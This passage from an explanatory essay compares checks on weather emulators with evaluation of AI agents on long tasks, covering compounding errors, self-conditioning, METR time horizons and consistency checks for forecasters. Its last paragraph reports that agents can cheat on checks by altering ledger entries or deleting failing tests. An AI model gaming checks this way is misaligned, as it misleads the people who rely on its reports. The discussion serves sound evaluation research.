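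Enforcing a good predictor does not necessarily help. Li and colleagues removed the patterns by forcing the networks to spread their attention evenly. Networks with one version of the attention unit then followed the nesting rule less often, but those with a more common version followed it more often. In the more common version, the patterns had therefore predicted the rule while hindering it. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6 percentage points on average, so an ordinary test would hardly have revealed either effect.

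These networks had at most about 150,000 parameters, and the researchers knew both candidate rules in advance. Nobody has a comparable list of rules a weather emulator might have learned. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting generalisation failures as still a significant challenge for current interpretation methods.

### When a broad accuracy score is enough

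Part of the difference between these cases comes from which models the researchers compared. Suppose that accuracy on new data equals accuracy on familiar data minus a constant, plus an independent deviation for each model. If s is the standard deviation of familiar accuracy across models and d is that of the deviations, then

R² = s² / (s² + d²)

If d is 1 percentage point, R² is 0.99 for a group of models whose accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, but only 0.2 for a group with a standard deviation of half a point. Miller and colleagues included everything from poor classifiers to excellent ones. The parentheses networks all had accuracies above 99 percent, and the taxi models all chose legal turns. Leading weather emulators also score similarly on many standard measures, so accuracy may identify the bad ones but be little help in choosing among the best.

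A narrow range can't explain the Camelyon17 results, where models with the same accuracy on familiar data differed by up to 45 points at the new hospital. The change of hospital altered much more than a new set of photographs collected by the old method would, and it affected a shortcut that some models relied on and others did not. ACE2 relied on a similar shortcut when it used carbon dioxide as a substitute for ocean warming.

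The image studies also mostly compare one broad average with another, and a generally better model will usually do well on both. Their results are therefore weak evidence about rare failures, such as a missed Category 5 cyclone.

A classifier judges each image separately, so a mistake on one does not affect the next. The taxi model continues from its own earlier moves, as an emulator does in a rollout, and long rides take it into situations that its ordinary test barely covers. Beckmann and colleagues found that states at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 moves from the destination made up 0.1 percent of ordinary rides but 5.4 percent of the long journeys. A model could fail in every one of those states and its score on the ordinary test would fall by only 0.1 percentage points.

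## AI agents on long tasks

Like the taxi model, AI agents build on their own earlier moves, but they do a much wider range of jobs. An agent is a language model that acts through software tools, such as by running a command or sending an email, and reads the result before choosing its next action. A long job can take hundreds of actions, and towards the end much of what the agent reads comes from its own earlier work.

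The comparison with weather emulators has three parts:

| Emulator | Agent |
|---|---|
| Error of a single six-hour forecast | Success rate on a single step or short task |
| Rollout, in which each output becomes the next input | Long task, in which the agent acts on its own earlier output |
| Conservation law, such as a constant mass of dry air | Condition that must hold throughout, such as accounts that balance or files that stay intact |

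Suppose an agent runs a small shop. It starts with $500 and no stock, buys 200 cans at $1 each and sells 50 of them at $2. It should then have $400 and 150 cans. If its records show $450, an auditor can tell there is an error without knowing what the agent should have bought. But if the agent had sold the 50 cans for 50 cents each, it would have $325 and 150 cans, and the books would balance even though the shop lost money. An emulator can likewise conserve water and still predict rain in the wrong place.

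### From one step to a hundred

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, begin with a simple model of long tasks. The agent gets each step right with the same probability p, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. It then completes t steps with probability pᵗ, and its success rate falls to s after about

H = ln s / ln p

steps. With s = 0.5, this gives:

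| Success on each step | Success over 100 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | about 6,900 |

Each time the error rate falls to a tenth, the agent can complete tasks about ten times as long.

Under these assumptions, single-step accuracy completely determines the chance of success on long tasks, so no other check could improve the prediction. But single-step accuracy is hard to measure precisely enough. An agent with 99 percent accuracy would fail most 100-step tasks, yet it has a 13 percent chance of a perfect score on a test of 200 single steps.

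### Repairs, and errors that breed errors

Real agents can notice and fix mistakes. Suppose an agent breaks something on 1 percent of steps and, while it is broken, has a 20 percent chance of repairing it at each step. The chance that nothing is broken after 100 steps is 95 percent, compared with 37 percent without repairs, and it is still 95 percent after 1,000 steps. But an agent can't repair some damage, such as deleting the only copy of a file, and the chance of having avoided that kind of damage keeps falling with each step, as in the calculation without repairs.

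Correcting mistakes seems to matter in practice. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which compared agents with human professionals, attributes agents' progress on longer tasks mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

Mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave language models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Five of the seven models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had been constant, it would have been about 95.5 percent or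 lower on every turn, including the first, so its accuracy evidently fell during the runs.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's record of its earlier answers. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, which suggests that a long input by itself lowers accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the record rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the earlier answers were all correct, but they also got worse when some were wrong.

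Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Because they controlled the history, the experiment shows that past errors cause later ones and are not just correlated with them. Single-step tests would miss the effect, just as one-step scores for emulators miss the growth of existing errors.

Self-conditioning can't explain how soon a model makes its first mistake, though, because the history contains no errors until then. In this research, that mistake defines the length of task a model can complete. Self-conditioning matters more afterwards, when it could make a run that contains errors harder to correct.

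Models that reason at length before answering did much better. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when their earlier answers were all wrong as when they were all correct, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Leading agents now reason before they act, so self-conditioning may be weaker in them than in the models that first showed it. But Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent tasks, such as simulated web shopping.

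In another test, the models had to add up many numbers in a single turn. GPT-5 could handle 2,176 numbers with at least 80 percent accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could handle 432. If the steps were independent, those results would correspond to about 99.99 and 99.95 percent accuracy per step, a difference that hardly any benchmark of short tasks could detect.

### Simulated businesses and repeated trials

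Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson introduced in 2025, gives an agent a simulated vending-machine business to run. Each task is easy, such as ordering stock, setting a price or paying a daily fee, but there are many of them. In the first tests, the best models made a profit in most runs. Every model also had runs that collapsed after it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and the models rarely recovered. The collapses had no clear connection with when the model's memory filled up. Those models are now well out of date, but the result still shows how an average can hide occasional severe failures.

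The benchmark scores the money and stock an agent ends up with. It does not test whether errors in the agent's accounts predict a later collapse, which would be the closest equivalent to a conservation check.

Other tests repeat the same task to measure an agent's reliability. *τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024) tested agents on requests from simulated customers. Even the best agents completed fewer than half of the tasks on a single try, and fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks on all eight tries. Models have improved greatly since then, but reliability is still harder to achieve than occasional success.

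*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each group started from a question that at least one of five AI models had got wrong in four tries. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and related questions, their average score fell to 85.8 percent, with a range of 80.5 to 92.4.

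Much of this drop may come simply from requiring four correct answers instead of one. If errors are independent, a model that is right 96 percent of the time gets all four answers right 85 percent of the time, and a model that is right 98 percent of the time does so 92 percent of the time. This 85 to 92 percent range is close to what Kelly and colleagues measured. For the best models, the stricter score may therefore add little to ordinary accuracy beyond making small differences easier to see.

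A consistency score is much more informative than a score that allows retries. Twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all scored at least 98.5 percent when one success in four attempts was enough, but their consistency scores ranged from 18.6 to 92.4 percent.

Consistency here means being right every time, so the test still needs an answer key, unlike a check on an emulator's mass budget. Kelly and colleagues also left out tools and long tasks so that the results would reflect the model alone. The test therefore doesn't show whether an agent that misreads a picture would notice its mistake at the next step or build a hundred further steps on it.

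### Time horizons

Time horizons directly measure how well AI agents perform on longer tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR, a nonprofit, pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50 percent horizon is the human time at which that chance is one half. It measures task difficulty rather than the agent's working time, and when agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people do.

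The original time-horizon paper put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

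A 50 percent success rate is too low for many uses. If an agent were equally likely to fail in each hour of human work, a 16-hour horizon at 50 percent would correspond to about 5 hours at 80 percent and only 14 minutes at 99 percent. METR does not report a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace.

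The chance of failure varies widely between tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If the agent had a 50 percent chance of success on every run, it would succeed in all six runs on fewer than 2 percent of tasks. An average success rate of 50 percent therefore includes many tasks that the agent completes reliably and many on which retrying doesn't help.

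Task length is also an uneven guide to difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily outside that range. If the failure rate per minute were constant, an agent that completed 95 percent of three-minute tasks would complete only 60 percent of 30-minute ones.

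The growth rate is better established than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, turning 16 hours into 7 or 37.

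The more important uncertainty about failure under new conditions is how far these results apply to other work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can check. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when METR judges the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Newsroom America describes a similar contrast in the November results. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

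Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a stronger claim, based on figures from OpenAI and Google about their internal work. At 80 percent success, the horizons implied by benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough, because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from an index of general capability, and the companies may define success differently. Even a much smaller gap would mean that scores on tidy tasks greatly overstate what agents can do on untidy ones. None of these comparisons includes a check on accounts or files, so they can't show whether one could have predicted the shortfall.

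### Logical consistency as a predictor of accuracy

A more direct test of a consistency check comes from a related area, forecasting world events with language models. A forecast for 2028 can't be scored until 2028, but it can be checked against the laws of probability immediately. If a model gives a candidate a 60 percent chance of winning and a 60 percent chance of not winning, at least one of those numbers must be wrong.

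Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into ten checks. The negation check requires

P(A) + P(not A) = 1

and the conditional check requires

P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B).

If a model assigns a candidate a 50 percent chance of being nominated and a 40 percent chance of winning if nominated, it should assign a 20 percent chance to both. Each inconsistency was measured by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities.

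They then built forecasters from eight language models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and compared the violations with the forecasters' Brier scores. They used 242 questions from prediction markets and 1,000 generated from news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with forecasting error:

| Measure | Prediction-market questions | News questions |
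|---|---|---|
| Conditional check | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conditional check with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Negation check | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Check on "A or B" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on college-level exam questions | 0.55 | 0.38 |

With a second, statistical measure of violations, the combined correlations were higher, at 0.85 and 0.66.

This is better evidence for a consistency check than most of the comparisons between weather emulators. The checks can be run without knowing outcomes, the conditional ones worked on both sets of questions, and they tracked forecasting error more closely than the exam did. But the same forecasters answered both sets, so the second isn't an independent confirmation. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a limited selection of forecasters and that the correlation is partly due to better models being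 both more consistent and more accurate.

An exam is also a fairly weak baseline. The obvious alternative is accuracy on earlier forecasting questions, and the study doesn't show that consistency adds any predictive power to that. It doesn't test a change in conditions either, since the questions were ordinary ones that resolved between May and August 2024.

A forecaster that answers 50 percent to every question passes seven of the ten checks. It passes the negation check, for example, because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, but fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 and the forecaster says 0.5. On the news questions, the three checks it fails had the strongest correlations in the trading measure, though one of them did poorly on the prediction-market questions. A check is probably more useful if a vague answer can't pass it. Vague answers could do well on the hydrostatic check for weather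 emulators, where the blurriest forecasts seemed the best balanced.

Paleka and colleagues also tried enforcing consistency with a program that asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusted the answers to agree. For example, probabilities of 0.5 for an event and 0.7 for its opposite become about 0.4 and 0.6. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rules the program enforced, but it did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other rules. The researchers tried only a few versions because of the cost, but the result makes sense because the adjustment adds no information about the event. If the event's true probability was 0.9, moving the forecast from 0.5 to 0.4 made it worse.

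### Where the analogy breaks down

The laws of probability are unusual in applying to every forecast. Most of an agent's work has few such exact laws. Any shop's accounts must balance, but no equation can be used to tell a good research plan from a bad one. Someone has to write the conditions for each job, and they may not hold at every moment, even when the work is going well. A programmer reorganising a large piece of software may break half of its tests in the morning and have them all passing again by evening. An agent that did the same would appear to be failing if someone checked at noon.

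Long tasks also tend to have many valid solutions. In Sinha and colleagues' adding task, only one total is correct at each turn, so a researcher can grade every step. Two agents building a website may make different choices from the start and both build a good one. A step that differs from a reference solution is therefore not evidence of an error, and "accuracy per step" has no clear meaning. Weather forecasts also diverge from the real weather, but the same physical laws apply to all of them.

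Agents can also use checks themselves. An emulator corrects a loss of air only if its developers have built in a way to do so, whereas an agent can count its stock, run its tests or restore a backup. This may be the most valuable use of a check, since it lets the agent repair a mistake that would otherwise go unnoticed. But it also makes the finished work a poorer guide to how often the agent makes mistakes. An agent that corrects its books every evening will hand over balanced accounts even if it makes many mistakes during the day. The number of corrections may be a better warning, much as the growing correction to CAMulator's rainfall revealed a fault that could not be seen in its closed water budget.

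Training a model to pass a check can make the check useless. Paleka and colleagues warn of this because their forecasters became more consistent without becoming more accurate. Agents can also cheat on a check, for example by changing a ledger entry to make the books balance or deleting a failing test. METR already uses automatic searches followed by human review to look for agents that exploit how its tasks are scored. A developer who wants early warning of such failures would need to keep some checks out of training and out of the agent's reach.
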